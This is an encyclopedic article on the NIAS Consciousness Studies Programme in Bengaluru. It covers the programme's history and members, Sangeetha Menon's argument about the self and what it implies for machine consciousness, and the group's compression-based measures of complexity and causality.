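# The NIAS Consciousness Studies Programme in Bengaluru and Its Work on Artificial Minds

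## What the programme is and which ideas it draws on

The NIAS Consciousness Studies Programme is a small research group at the National Institute of Advanced Studies (NIAS) in Bengaluru, India, led by the philosopher Sangeetha Menon. Its members study consciousness and the self through Indian philosophy, psychology, neuroscience and computing, and some of them also work on artificial intelligence. Consciousness here means subjective experience, such as what it is like to taste salt or have a toothache. Machine consciousness would be such experience in an artificial system, and is distinct from intelligent behaviour. Members publish under their own names, so their views about machines are their own and not the programme's.

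The industrialist J. R. D. Tata founded the National Institute of Advanced Studies (NIAS) to bring scientists and humanities scholars together with leaders from government and industry. It became a registered society on 20 June 1988, according to its brochure *Humanistic Leadership in an AI Driven World* (2025). The institute is on the campus of the much larger Indian Institute of Science, and its first director was the nuclear physicist Raja Ramanna. The consciousness programme belongs to its School of Humanities.

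### How it began

The National Institute of Advanced Studies has given two slightly different accounts of the programme's founding, neither of which includes a founding date. According to its profile *Sangeetha Menon*, Menon joined in January 1996 and then started the programme with the physicist B. V. Sreekantan. The institute also claims there that the programme was the first academic group in India to study consciousness across disciplines. According to the *NIAS Newsletter* (2016), the activities began in the early 1990s when Sreekantan arrived, and Menon and the others came later. Both accounts can be true if Sreekantan's own reading and lecturing count as the first activity and "the programme" means the group he and Menon then formed.

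Sreekantan's recollections agree with this. He was a cosmic-ray physicist who had directed the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research in Mumbai for twelve years and moved to Bengaluru in 1992, according to CERN Courier's obituary *B V Sreekantan 1925–2019* (2020). In Frontline's interview *The quest for ultimate reality* (2015), he said that he had been about to leave for two years at MIT when Ramanna persuaded him to join NIAS instead and let him choose his subject. He recalled that *Shadows of the Mind*, by the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, had just appeared and convinced him that physicists could contribute to the study of consciousness. The book argues that human understanding is not computation and may depend on quantum processes in the brain. But it was published in 1994, two years after his move, so either the consciousness work started somewhat later than his arrival or he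 was thinking of Penrose's earlier book, *The Emperor's New Mind*.

Sreekantan first hoped to run experiments with Bengaluru's National Institute of Mental Health and Neurosciences, but found it had no suitable instruments and turned to theory. He was already familiar with philosophy. In his memoir, *Reflections on My Life* (2018), he recalls a physics teacher who made him learn the whole Bhagavad Gita by heart. Menon had written her doctoral thesis on the concept of consciousness in the Gita. The memoir also lists his usual lecture topics on consciousness, which range from scientific explanation to the quantum vacuum but do not include machines.

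### Members and money

The people who joined them came from very different fields. Anindya Sinha did his doctorate on the genetics and biochemistry of yeast, then turned to the behaviour and cognition of wild primates. His curriculum vitae, *Anindya Sinha* (2025), dates his work at NIAS from November 1996 and lists Western and Indian philosophy of mind among his interests since then. V. V. Binoy is a cognitive scientist who studies large freshwater fish and how the public understands science. The National Institute of Advanced Studies' *Faculty* page lists public acceptance of AI among his topics. Sisir Roy is a theoretical physicist with a particular interest in quantum effects in biology. Nithin Nagaraj trained as an electrical engineer and works on chaos, information theory and brain-inspired machine learning. He joined in October 2015, according to the National Institute of Advanced Studies'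 profile *Nithin Nagaraj*.

The programme's younger members include Shankar Rajaraman, who was a doctoral student there in 2016 and has written with Menon on Indian psychology, and Saurabh Todariya, a philosopher who edited the programme's 2024 book on AI with Menon and Tilak Agerwala. In October 2019, Rajaraman, Todariya and Nagaraj led a session on consciousness and causality, listed in the National Institute of Advanced Studies' *Past Events*. It drew on a mix of sources typical of the group: integrated information theory, phenomenology (the philosophical study of experience as one lives it) and Kashmir Saivism.

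In January 2016 the group had six faculty members, a post-doctoral associate and three doctoral students. The National Institute of Advanced Studies' *Annual Report 2023* (2024) lists three faculty members, Menon, Roy and Nagaraj, and five doctoral students. Sreekantan had died in October 2019. Sinha and Binoy were now listed under the Animal Behaviour and Cognition Programme, and neither Rajaraman nor Todariya was on the consciousness programme's list of faculty and students.

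Nagaraj has since changed position too. He now heads the NIAS Complex Systems Programme, and the National Institute of Advanced Studies' *Complex Systems* page lists his 2026 papers, including one on detecting hallucinations in language models. PeerJ's author profile *Nithin Nagaraj* describes him as head of that programme and still a member of the Consciousness Studies Programme. The computational research that people associate with the Consciousness Studies Programme is now based mainly in the Complex Systems Programme, which is in a different school of the institute. Menon was still head of the Consciousness Studies Programme at the start of 2026. Roy was an honorary visiting professor at NIAS in August of that year.

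The programme has been funded project by project. The National Institute of Advanced Studies' *Consciousness Studies* page lists three funders for 2020–21: the Tata Trusts (a group of Indian charities) and two schemes of the government's Department of Science and Technology, CSRI for cognitive science and SATYAM for yoga and meditation. In 2023–24 the Indian Council of Philosophical Research paid for work on philosophy and health, a government science board paid for the research on causality and neural networks, and the Tata Trusts supported a study of how viewers respond to Indian paintings. None of the funded projects described for those years was designed to test whether a machine is conscious.

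The wider institute's director, Shailesh Nayak, wrote in the 2023–24 report that its finances were "still precarious" and that the Tata grants did not cover salaries. He was reorganising the institute's activities around climate and energy, sustainable development, and security, a list that does not include consciousness.

### Conferences and books

For most of its history, the programme's visible output was meetings and edited volumes. The International Society for Science and Religion's profile *Prof Sangeetha Menon* describes a 1998 conference at NIAS as the first in India on consciousness to bring scientists and philosophers together. Later conferences covered consciousness and genetics (2002), "Science and Beyond" (2003), and consciousness, experience and ways of knowing (2006). NIAS also published a volume named after the 2006 conference that year, edited by Menon, with perspectives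 from science, philosophy and the arts.

AI was a small part of the international conference held on 5–7 January 2012. *Looking Within*, the National Institute of Advanced Studies' announcement, lists AI on the first day, alongside neurophysics and quantum mechanics. The second day covered animal consciousness and cognitive neuroscience, and the third covered psychiatry and philosophy of the brain. Of the six themes in the call for papers, "Consciousness and physics of Intelligence" was the closest to machines; the others were about selves, bodies, brains and animals. The conference partner was a foundation set up by the physicist Mani Bhaumik.

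Two Springer books came out in 2014. Menon, Sinha and Sreekantan edited *Interdisciplinary Perspectives on Consciousness and the Self*, and Menon alone wrote *Brain, Self and Consciousness*, where she develops her argument about the self. A further conference, on consciousness, cognition and culture, took place on 9–11 December 2015. In 2018 Springer published *Self, Culture and Consciousness*, which Menon edited with Nagaraj and Binoy. (NIAS's own publication list has the title as "Self, Consciousness and Culture", with the last two nouns the other way round.)

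More recently, Menon has appeared at outside meetings as much as at the programme's own. The Indian Institute of Science's *Speakers* page for its *2nd Neuroscience of Consciousness Workshop 2025* (2025) lists eight speakers, including Menon, Sinha, a psychiatrist, a neuroscientist and an electrical engineer who works on AI. Menon was due to run a five-day NIAS course on leadership and AI for about 25 senior executives and officials in August 2025. On 2 January 2026, the Theosophical Society, a spiritual organisation with its headquarters in Chennai, showed her recorded lecture *Being, Consciousness, and the Future in an AI-Driven World* (2026). On 7 August 2026, Roy chaired *Reframing Dynamism* (2026), a public lecture at NIAS on a concept from Kashmir Saivism.

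### Experience, function and information

Intelligence is the ability to do things such as solve problems, learn, plan and hold a conversation, so it can be measured by performance. Consciousness is having any experience at all, and performance is at best indirect evidence of it. A person dozing with a headache is conscious but isn't solving anything, while a chess program can beat grandmasters, though hardly anyone thinks it enjoys winning. Whether intelligence and consciousness can be separated in every case is disputed, but an argument that a machine is intelligent does not by itself show that it is conscious.

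In 1995 the philosopher David Chalmers gave the name "hard problem" to the question of why any of the brain's processing comes with experience. He contrasted it with "easy" questions that a mechanism would answer, such as how the brain tells red from green, directs attention, or produces a verbal report. Chalmers argues that one could know every mechanism and still coherently ask why the processing does not happen without experience. Critics reply that the question will fade once the mechanisms are known in enough detail, as questions about a special life force did in biology. Menon thinks Chalmers leaves out the problem of the experiencer to whom the experience belongs, which she calls the "harder problem".

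Functionalism is the view most favourable to conscious machines. It defines pain by its causal role, as a state that injury brings about and that leads to wincing, distress and a wish for relief. This definition does not require neurons, so silicon with the right organisation could be in pain too. The standard objection is that a system could fill the role and feel nothing. But the hard problem does not rule out conscious machines, and Chalmers himself holds that the same fine-grained organisation would bring the same experience. He asks the reader to imagine a surgeon replacing a brain's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. The person's behaviour and reports never change, and it is hard to believe that their experience would fade without their noticing.

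Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, gives a different answer. The theory identifies consciousness with the degree to which a system, as a whole, constrains its own past and future states beyond what its parts do separately. Its measure is Φ (phi). In simplified form:

Φ(S) = min over P of D(S, S cut by P)

Here S is the system in its present state, P is a way of cutting it into parts, and D is the distance between the probabilities that the state fixes for the system's past and future with its connections intact and those it fixes after the cut. One tries every cut and keeps the one that makes the least difference. If some cut makes no difference, Φ is zero and, according to the theory, the system is unconscious. This is true of any network whose signals run only forward, however clever its output. Φ depends on the physical causal structure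 of the hardware and not on the program, so a computer that simulated a brain perfectly could still have almost no Φ, a result that a functionalist has to reject.

The theory is also very hard to apply. Ten elements can be grouped in more than 100,000 ways, and the number grows faster than exponentially as elements are added, so nobody can compute Φ for a brain. Researchers use simpler measures instead. The programme's own measure, Network Causal Activity, is one attempt to judge a level of consciousness from causal influence between recorded brain regions.

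### The Indian schools

Western philosophers mostly start from matter and ask how experience arises. Advaita Vedanta, the non-dual Hindu school whose classical teacher is Sankara (about the eighth century), starts from consciousness. It holds that consciousness is the one fundamental reality, Brahman, that each person's true self is identical with it, and that the world of separate things is an appearance. Thoughts, perceptions and memories belong to the mind, an instrument that has no awareness of its own and seems conscious only because consciousness shows through it, as a mirror seems bright in sunlight. On this view neither a brain nor a computer chip produces consciousness, so an Advaitin who denies that a machine is conscious has to explain why consciousness shows through the brain and not the chip.

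Sreekantan likened Brahman to the quantum vacuum, the state of lowest energy from which particles arise, and the everyday world to the vacuum's appearance in three dimensions. The analogy is loose and does not help solve the hard problem of consciousness. Brahman and the vacuum are both supposed to underlie everything, but physicists define the vacuum by equations that do not describe experience, whereas Sankara held that Brahman is consciousness.

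The yogic account, which goes back to Patanjali's *Yoga Sutras*, also treats the mind as unconscious, but it is dualist. It separates many pure selves, each a mere witness, from matter, which includes intellect, the sense of "I" and the faculty that coordinates the senses. Yoga is the stilling of the mind's movements, after which the witness no longer mistakes itself for them. In 2024, Menon and her doctoral student Pushya Gautama found three conceptions of the self in the *Caraka Samhita*, a classical text of Ayurvedic medicine: the embodied sufferer of this life, a self that carries the results of its actions through many lives, and an unchanging core that sees all actions, similar to the yogic witness.

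In a 2025 article, Gautama and Menon also examined how the *Caraka Samhita* treats plants. The text allows one to infer consciousness from sentience, and its commentator Cakrapanidatta holds that plants are sentient and even have some self-awareness. The text also treats plants as raw material for medicines, a conflict that Gautama and Menon acknowledge. The example shows how far a criterion of consciousness can be from intelligence, since a plant can meet this one without solving any problem.

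Kashmir Saivism, a non-dual tantric tradition that flourished from about the ninth to the eleventh century, agrees with Advaita that consciousness is the one reality but holds that it is active. Consciousness pulsates (the term is *spanda*, the subject of the lecture that Roy chaired), and the world is its real expression. Above all, it is aware of itself. The philosopher Utpaladeva argued that displaying information is not enough for consciousness, since a crystal takes on the colours of whatever stands near it but remains inert because it does not grasp that it is doing so. Liberation is *pratyabhijna*, the recognition that one's own self is this self-aware consciousness. In a project described on the NIAS programme page, members of the programme have tried to connect this idea to information theory and AI through causal structure. The description does not define self-recognition in a way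 that could be tested on a machine.

Buddhist philosophers deny that there is a lasting self, which all three of these Hindu traditions take for granted. According to the doctrine of no-self, a person is a stream of momentary events of five kinds: bodily form, feeling, perception, mental formations such as intentions, and consciousness. Each event arises from earlier conditions and passes away. An old dialogue compares the person to a chariot, which is just its wheels, axle and frame arranged in a certain way. On this view, there is pain but no separate self that has it. Someone who accepts this would not treat a machine's lack of an inner self as a reason to think it unconscious, because humans have no such self either. For someone who thinks that every experience needs an experiencer, that lack may be the best reason to think the machine unconscious.

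## The argument from the self and what it implies for machines

In her main works on the self, Menon writes about people and mentions machines only in passing. She holds that every experience belongs to someone, and that brain science does not explain who or what that someone is. If she is right, a computer could do everything a brain does and there might still be nobody there to experience it.

### The harder problem

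In her 2014 book, Menon claims that the experiencer is harder to explain than experience itself, which is the subject of Chalmers's hard problem. Posina (2020) explains this claim with a cylinder in *Hard, Harder, and the Hardest Problem*, a paper written at the programme. The cylinder looks like a circle from above and a rectangle from the front. Each appearance requires a viewpoint, and no collection of appearances can produce a viewpoint. Posina concludes that a self must already exist before anyone can experience anything, so the self cannot be made of experiences.

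Menon had been working towards this for over a decade, starting with Menon (2002), in *Binding Experiences for a First-Person Approach*, and continuing with Menon (2010), in *Brain-Challenged Self and Self-Challenged Brain*. Put together from those two papers, her argument runs roughly like this:

1. To explain consciousness, one has to explain experience, and above all its unity. (2002)
2. Experience involves an object, a result and an experiencer, and each matters for understanding the others. (2002)
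3. A person's experiences at any moment are distinct but belong to one subject. Menon's example is eating an apple while watching the waves, feeling the wind, hearing a boatman and missing the rivers of Kerala. (2010)
4. Each experience comes with a sense of owning it. This sense expresses a background awareness that is always present and is not directed at any object. (2010)
5. A description of neurons leaves this out. Someone who could watch their own pain neurons through a scanner while in pain would see nothing that equalled the pain. (2010)
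6. So the self is not reducible to neural processes, and the study of consciousness should give it a central place. (2010)

The fourth step is the weakest. Menon accuses the philosopher Michael Tye and others of confusing the phenomenal self (how the self seems in experience) with the ontological self (what really exists). The distinction is useful, but it also counts against her, because a sense of ownership is only how things seem. Tye can account for unity without an owner. He thinks a person has just one bodily experience at a time, whose content includes both the itch and the ache, so nothing has to join them. Menon replies that people have feelings, such as fear and elation, that do not depend on the senses. This is a good objection to Tye's emphasis on the body, but it doesn't show that a unified experience needs a separate unifier.

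In an endorsement of Menon's 2014 book, the philosopher Michel Bitbol says its underlying observation is that anything known, including the brain, presupposes a knower. This is true of knowledge, but it doesn't follow that the knower could exist without the brain. Stars would exist even if there were no astronomers to know about them.

It is also unclear whether the harder problem is a separate problem. If every experience has a subject, then explaining why there is experience also explains why there are subjects. To keep the two problems separate, Menon needs the self to exist before any particular experience and independently of it, which the fourth step was supposed to establish.

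### How the brain and the self "challenge" each other

In 2010 Menon suggested that the most important problem may be how the brain and the self affect each other, rather than the hard problem. A "brain-challenged self" is one that has to cope with what the brain does to it, usually after an injury. In Capgras syndrome, for example, a man recognises his mother's face but insists that she is an impostor. The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran argues that the brain's face-recognition areas have lost their connection to the amygdala, which registers emotional significance, so the man feels nothing when he sees his mother. Menon asks why he doesn't simply find the face unfamiliar. She tentatively answers that the self always tries to make sense of things, even when brain damage causes the puzzle.

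A "self-challenged brain" is one that changes in response to a person's hopes and efforts. Menon's examples include blind people who use the vOICe, a device that turns a camera's view into sound. Brighter objects sound louder, higher ones have a higher pitch, and those on the left sound in the left ear. When users identify objects this way, brain areas that normally handle vision become active. Menon proposes the term "self-correlates of consciousness" for things like love, hope and creativity, which she thinks change how the brain works. The name is modelled on neural correlates, the brain activity that goes with a given experience.

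These cases show that people try hard to make sense of their injuries and that brains are very adaptable, but not that anything other than the brain does the adapting. Amir Amedi and colleagues, whose work Menon cites, found that one "visual" area responds to an object's shape whether the information comes from sight, touch or hearing. An area like that could process the sounds without a separate self to direct it.

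Her most dramatic case is a story by the surgeon Scott Haig about a dying man who woke up for about five minutes to say goodbye to his family, even though tumours had, according to Haig, replaced nearly all of his brain. Haig concluded that the man's mind had forced its way through a broken brain. The story is very thin evidence that a mind can act without a working brain, because Haig heard it from a nurse the next morning and nobody measured what the remaining tissue could still do.

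### The first-person method and its Indian sources

In 2002, Menon complained that scientists choose to study experience because it is unified and subjective, then use methods that remove both qualities. She does not object to brain research, but she wanted to add disciplined study of experience from the inside, and she looked for models in Indian philosophy and theatre.

Classical Indian treatises often begin by stating their theme, their purpose and who is qualified to study them. Menon cites the *Tattvabodha*, a primer of Advaita in which Sankara requires the student to tell the real from the unreal, be dispassionate about pleasure, practise certain virtues and want liberation. The inquirer's state of mind is therefore part of the method, much as a scientist has to calibrate an instrument before trusting it.

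Menon's theatrical model is the *Natya Sastra*, an ancient manual of drama that describes 36 kinds of glance in detail. In the compassionate glance, for example, the upper eyelid droops with tears. The actor must take on the character's grief but stay detached enough to tell the story, while the spectator shares the grief without forgetting whose it is. Menon takes this as proof that exact outward description and inner experience can go together. She mentions Abhinavagupta, the Kashmiri philosopher who wrote on both aesthetics and consciousness, only briefly in the 2002 paper, for adding a ninth emotion, peace, to the manual's original eight. The National Institute of Advanced Studies lists him with Sankara among the thinkers she later worked on.

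The main problem with a first-person method is that trained people disagree. After decades of practice, an Advaitin may report an unchanging self and a Buddhist may report that there is none. Menon mentions two classical tests of knowledge: it must be new, and it must not contradict anything else known. The two reports contradict each other, so the tests can't settle which is right.

Menon's account of the self owes most to the Bhagavad Gita and Sankara. In the Gita, the self is the knower, and heat, cold, pleasure and pain are passing contacts that it can learn to endure. Menon also cites the Gita's instruction to lift oneself up by one's own efforts, and sets it beside accounts of people living with spinal injuries. She takes from Vedanta the idea that consciousness is self-luminous, meaning that it reveals itself as well as its object, as a lamp does.

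Sankara's view fits awkwardly with Menon's argument, though, because her argument starts from the ownership of experience. He held that pure consciousness has no object and belongs to nobody, and that the individual owner of experiences is part of the appearance that knowledge dispels. The psychologist James Barrell, who also endorsed the 2014 book, reads Menon's "core self" as equivalent to the space of consciousness. That would bring her closer to Sankara, but a space in which experiences occur is not obviously someone who has them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sankara accepted non-duality on the authority of the Upanishads alone and thought that logic could not prove it, so he cannot supply an independent proof either.

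### From the self to machines

In 2010 Menon criticised the view that the mind is a kind of computer. She asked whether people are machine-like and only carry out rule-based tasks, and quoted the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux's remark that the kind of mind cognitive scientists model can play chess, and even cheat, without feeling guilty. Part of this criticism is dated because language models learn from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, so it isn't enough to say that minds do more than follow rules. The point about guilt still applies, since a model can write a convincing apology whether or not it feels anything.

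Her later criticism of theories of embodied cognition, which hold that thinking depends on having a body and acting with it, is relevant to robots. Menon (2016), in *The ‘Outer Self’ and the ‘Inner Body’*, objects that these theories put the body in the place of the self, which makes free will, character and moral choice seem flimsy. Aditya Murthy, a neuroscientist at the Indian Institute of Science, thinks that an AI might need agency over its own body before it could be conscious, but on Menon's premises a body would not be enough.

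In these works she does not draw the conclusion that machines cannot be conscious. One can construct an argument for it from her premises, but three of its five steps are inference:

1. Every experience belongs to an experiencer. (Menon)
2. Neither neural processing nor the body accounts for the experiencer. (Menon)
3. So computation and a robot body would not account for one either. (Inference)
4. Engineers give a machine nothing except computation and a body. (Inference)
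5. So a machine has no experiencer and is not conscious. (Inference)

The last step doesn't follow. If the self is not a product of the body, then parents don't give their children a self by making their bodies, yet children have one. The argument needs a reason why selves come with brains and never with machines.

Even the first premise is open to doubt. In *AI and Consciousness*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) discusses ten features that might be essential to all consciousness. Menon relies on three of them: subjectivity, unity and luminosity, which is roughly an awareness of one's own experience. Schwitzgebel argues that neither introspection nor the analysis of concepts can tell us which of the ten are essential. This is a serious difficulty for a first-person method, because people who look inward find human experience, and other kinds might differ. And if subjectivity is essential,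 that rules out only machines that lack it.

### The functionalist's objection

A functionalist would say that the experiencer is nothing more than what it does. Menon lists five main features of the self: being (or "am-ness"), continuity, adherence, coherence and unity. All but the first look like functions that a system could perform, as does making sense of a confusing situation, which she attributes to the self in Capgras syndrome.

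The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, whom Menon discusses at length, has an account of this kind, though a biological one. In his account, the brain first keeps an unconscious map of the state of the body, which he calls the proto-self. A core self arises whenever an object changes that map, and an autobiographical self develops from memories and expectations. Some patients lose the autobiographical self and keep the core self, as one would expect if the two depended on different brain processes. Damasio divides the problem of consciousness much as Menon does. He asks how the brain produces its "movie" and how it produces the sense that the movie has an owner, but he thinks the second problem is nested within the first.

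Menon's best reply is that Damasio explains the *sense* of an owner, while she is asking about the owner. A robot could store a detailed model of itself, label it "me" and use it to plan, and one could still ask whether anyone was there. This is reasonable, but it restates the hard problem for the self. People who think a functional account can answer the hard problem will think it can answer this too. Those who don't can still accept that machines could be conscious, as Chalmers does. So the harder problem adds little to the case against functionalism unless one already accepts that the self is something separate.

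### The Buddhist's objection

The seventh-century Buddhist philosopher Dharmakirti agreed that awareness is self-luminous but denied that there is a self. If a person were aware of seeing red only because a second mental event observed the seeing, a third event would have to observe the second, and so on forever. To avoid this regress, Dharmakirti held that the seeing reveals itself as it happens, so no separate observer is needed.

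*Can Self-Awareness Exist Without a Self?*, an essay on a lecture by Isabelle Ratié at the Collège de France, compares this view with that of Prabhakara, a philosopher of the Hindu Mimamsa school. Prabhakara described experience in nearly the same way but held that the subject appears in every moment of awareness, along with the object and the cognition. Because the two agreed about what experience is like but disagreed about what exists, Menon needs a further argument to get from self-luminosity to a self.

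Memory is probably her best candidate. Someone who misses the rivers of Kerala remembers them as places she herself saw. Buddhists explain this by saying that earlier mental events leave traces that cause later ones. Hindu critics answered that a teacher's thoughts also cause a pupil's thoughts, yet the pupil doesn't remember the teacher's childhood. Buddhists can reply that memory needs a causal chain that runs through a single body and mind. That seems adequate, although it takes some work to say exactly which chains count.

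Posina has two other replies. David Hume looked inward and found only perceptions, never a self. Posina says this merely shows that a method for detecting experiences doesn't detect subjects, which is fair but isn't evidence that subjects exist. Posina also compares the self to a set whose elements are experiences. Removing all the elements leaves an empty set, so a self could exist without any experiences. But standard set theory has only one empty set, so if selves worked like this, everyone in dreamless sleep would be the same self. An Advaitin might welcome that result, but it doesn't support the view that each person has a separate self.

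Some Buddhists reject consciousness as well as the self. In *Buddhist Physicalism III*, the philosopher Mark Siderits explores the idea that consciousness is an illusion, something that a useful theory posits. He also raises the objection that an illusion has to appear to someone, who would then be conscious.

If Dharmakirti is right, lacking a self would not prevent a machine from being conscious. But when a computer reports on its own state, one state represents another, and Dharmakirti denied that awareness works that way. To tell whether a machine is conscious, one would have to find out whether any of its states reveals itself, and nobody has a test for that.

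### Why brains and not computers?

If matter never produces consciousness, it is hard to see why consciousness should be more likely to accompany brains than computers. This is the most damaging objection to any argument from Menon's premises against machine consciousness, because someone can accept all of those premises and still raise it.

Traditional Advaitins answer that a living being has a subtle body, which includes the mind and the senses and passes from one life to the next. In their view, consciousness shines through the subtle body, and a machine has no subtle body because no being has been reborn in it. This distinguishes people from computers only for someone who already believes in rebirth. Even then, nothing in the doctrine obviously prevents a subtle body from entering a suitable machine.

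Menon's 2010 paper could support a less demanding answer. She writes that the self is constantly emerging from a person's interaction with nature, society and their own mind. That could explain why a human has a self and a newly assembled computer doesn't. But it fits badly with the eternal self of the Gita verses that open the paper, and it would allow a machine with the right sort of history to develop a self.

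Another way out is to say that consciousness is everywhere. Vaidya and Siddharth (2025), in *Rāmānuja’s cosmopsychist-panentheistic solution to the hard problem of consciousness*, connect the recent revival of panpsychism, the view that mind is a basic feature of the world, with growing interest in classical Indian philosophy. They take from the medieval Vedantin Ramanuja a cosmopsychist view, in which the basic conscious thing is the cosmos as a whole. Cosmopsychists have to explain how one consciousness divides into many separate subjects before they can say whether a computer is one of them.

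Some philosophers have tried to connect the Indian schools with a theory that distinguishes between physical systems. Biernacki (2016), in *Connecting Consciousness to Physical Causality*, finds strong similarities between Abhinavagupta's account of subjectivity and integrated information theory. If that comparison holds, a follower of Abhinavagupta could say that causal structure separates brains from ordinary computers. That difference would lie in the hardware, and engineers could in principle build different hardware.

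### Nagaraj, Roy and Posina

Nithin Nagaraj is more explicit about machines than Menon is in these works. In *The Feeling of Being*, a 2024 article from the Indian Institute of Science, he says that an AI won't laugh at a joke because it is only processing, and that "understanding is a conscious experience." The joke is a poor test now that chatbots can explain jokes and reply with laughter. His second point is a definition. If understanding has to be conscious, nobody can show that a machine understands, however well it performs, without first showing that it is conscious.

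In the same article he compares the brain to a radio, which is necessary for hearing a song but doesn't generate it. The title of his 2022 essay, "Whirlpools in Universal Consciousness", suggests a similar view, in which individual minds are local patterns in something larger. A well-known objection to the radio analogy is that damaging a radio makes the song crackle or stop but doesn't change the lyrics, whereas damage to a brain can change what a person remembers, believes and cares about. The analogy also fits poorly with scepticism about machines, because radios are machines, and if the brain is a receiver, someone might learn to build another one.

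His talk at the institute on 29 March 2023 was more cautious. According to the abstract, NIAS's *Borders of Consciousness* (2023), he started from the difference between the "I" that perceives and what it perceives, and compared two types of model meant to accommodate both. He described each as at best an approximation to reality and stated no preference in the abstract. The talk was also to include a live experiment in which the audience would look for the borders of their own consciousness, so he shares Menon's interest in first-person methods.

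Sisir Roy and Posina have approached the mind through category theory, the mathematics of structures and the relations between them. In the 2020 paper, which extends work with Roy, Posina treats ordinary knowing as similar to doing mathematics. A mathematician studying graphs notices that they consist of dots and arrows, and then models any graph as a pair of functions:

source, target: Arrows → Dots

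Each arrow has a starting dot and an ending dot. A doctrine, in the mathematical sense, determines which theories and models of this kind are available. Posina compares concepts to theories, and the self to a doctrine, because a person's self determines how things appear to them.

Posina's argument is meant to support Menon, but it may support the functionalist more. Posina says that a self-aware system must at least contain a representation of itself, and plenty of software does. Posina adds that a human self involves much more knowledge than mathematics does, but more knowledge of the same kind would not rule out self-aware machines either.

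Roy and Posina have also written a chapter on category theory and *sunyata*, the Buddhist doctrine of emptiness, which the National Institute of Advanced Studies lists among the programme's publications. According to this doctrine, nothing has a nature of its own apart from its relations to other things. Category theory has a real parallel in the Yoneda lemma, according to which an object's relations to all the other objects in its category determine it completely, up to a relabelling of its parts. But a self that consisted of its relations would not be the independent owner on which Menon's argument depends. The mathematics also does not address feeling, since two systems could have the same abstract structure whether or not either of them was conscious.

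### Plants

Gautama and Menon's article on plants in the *Caraka Samhita* shows how members of the programme have approached a non-human mind. Gautama and Menon discuss the inference from sentience to consciousness and use the text's theory of *sparsa*, or touch, to consider whether plants have minds. The article is about how to read a classical text, and its abstract does not mention AI.

It is still a striking change from 2010, when Menon wrote that the self that enriches human lives is not found in animals. The two positions are compatible if plants have a simple awareness and only humans have the richer self. The claim about plants also comes from the text's commentator, Cakrapanidatta. But if simple awareness is enough for consciousness, a machine without a human kind of self could be conscious too. The inference from sentience doesn't help to decide whether a machine is conscious, because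 sentience already means the capacity to feel, and it is hard to tell whether something that responds to touch or light also feels it.

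## Computational work: measuring consciousness and imitating neurons

Nithin Nagaraj and two doctoral students at the programme, Aditi Kathpalia and N. B. Harikrishnan, worked on two engineering problems: how to judge a level of consciousness from brain recordings, and how to build a classifier out of units that fire chaotically, as some neurons do. Even taken together, the papers don't support the conclusion that the group was on its way to building or detecting a conscious machine.

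### Effort-To-Compress

The measurement work starts from the idea that a regular sequence is easier to compress than an irregular one. Effort-To-Compress is the number of steps that one particular compression algorithm needs. At each step, the algorithm finds the most common pair of neighbouring symbols and replaces it with a new symbol. It stops when the remaining symbols are all the same or only one is left. Balasubramanian and Nagaraj (2016), in *Cardiac Aging Detection Using Complexity Measures*, work through the string 11010010:

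1. 11010010 → 12202 (the pair 10 occurs three times, so 2 replaces it)
2. 12202 → 3202 (every pair now occurs once, so the algorithm takes the first)
3. 3202 → 402
4. 402 → 52
5. 52 → 6

The answer is 5. To compare strings of different lengths, one divides by the largest possible value, the length minus one, which here gives 5/7, or about 0.71. The more regular string 10101010 turns into 2222 in one step and scores 1/7, while a string of eight identical symbols scores 0.

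A real signal must first be turned into symbols by sorting its values into a few bins. Balasubramanian and Nagaraj did this with the intervals between heartbeats in twenty people aged 21 to 34 and twenty aged 68 to 81, recorded while they lay watching Disney's *Fantasia*. The older group's heartbeats were less complex on average. Effort-To-Compress could detect this from 10 intervals with eight bins, but with four bins it needed 20, more than either of the rival measures, so the result depends on how the data are binned. The film was meant to keep everyone awake, so the study also shows that the complexity of a bodily signal can differ between groups that are equally conscious.

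In the same year, *A Compression-Complexity Measure of Integrated Information* (2016) used Effort-To-Compress to build a more practical measure of integrated information.

### Compression-Complexity Causality

Researchers often want to know whether one recorded signal influences another. The usual tool, Granger causality, tests whether the past of signal Y helps to predict signal X better than X's own past does alone. Kathpalia and Nagaraj (2019), in *Data-based intervention approach for Complexity-Causality measure*, proposed looking at compressibility instead. Let ΔX be a short window of X, and let X_past and Y_past be the stretches of each signal just before it. A plus sign means joining two stretches end to end, and a comma means compressing two sequences together:

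CC(ΔX | X_past) = ETC(X_past + ΔX) − ETC(X_past)

CC(ΔX | X_past, Y_past) = ETC(X_past + ΔX, Y_past + ΔX) − ETC(X_past, Y_past)

CCC(Y→X) = average CC(ΔX | X_past) − average CC(ΔX | X_past, Y_past)

The first line is the complexity the new window adds to X's own past. Suppose X_past is 1010, which takes one step to compress. If the next two symbols are 10, the pattern continues and the longer string still takes one step, so the window adds nothing. If they are 01, the string takes four steps, so the window adds three. The second line is the same quantity with Y's past included, and the third is the difference between the two, averaged over many windows. A result near zero means Y has no detectable influence on X. A positive result means Y's past affects X in much the same way as X's own past, and a negative one means it affects X differently.

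Kathpalia and Nagaraj tested their measure on simulated signals, where they knew the right answer. In one simulation, X depended on the value of Y a hundred steps earlier. Their measure got the direction right at every strength of coupling, while transfer entropy, another standard measure, got it backwards. Theirs was also more reliable when they deleted data points at random. On real counts of a microscopic predator and its prey, it showed a stronger influence from predator to prey, as they expected.

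Their other test on real data, from the giant nerve fibres of squid, is less convincing. Experimenters had applied a current to each fibre and recorded its voltage. The measure indicated influence in both directions, which Kathpalia and Nagaraj interpret as mutual dependence. But if the experimenters had fixed the current in advance, the voltage couldn't have affected it, and the apparent influence of voltage on current would be a false positive.

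Kathpalia and Nagaraj also claim that their measure goes beyond association to intervention, the second rung of what the computer scientist Judea Pearl calls the ladder of causation. This claim seems too strong. An intervention in Pearl's sense changes the system, for example by giving a patient a drug, but Kathpalia and Nagaraj splice together pieces of existing recordings. *Measuring Causality* (2019) defends the splicing as the best possible with data alone. That may be so, but two systems that produced identical recordings would get identical scores, even if their causes differed.

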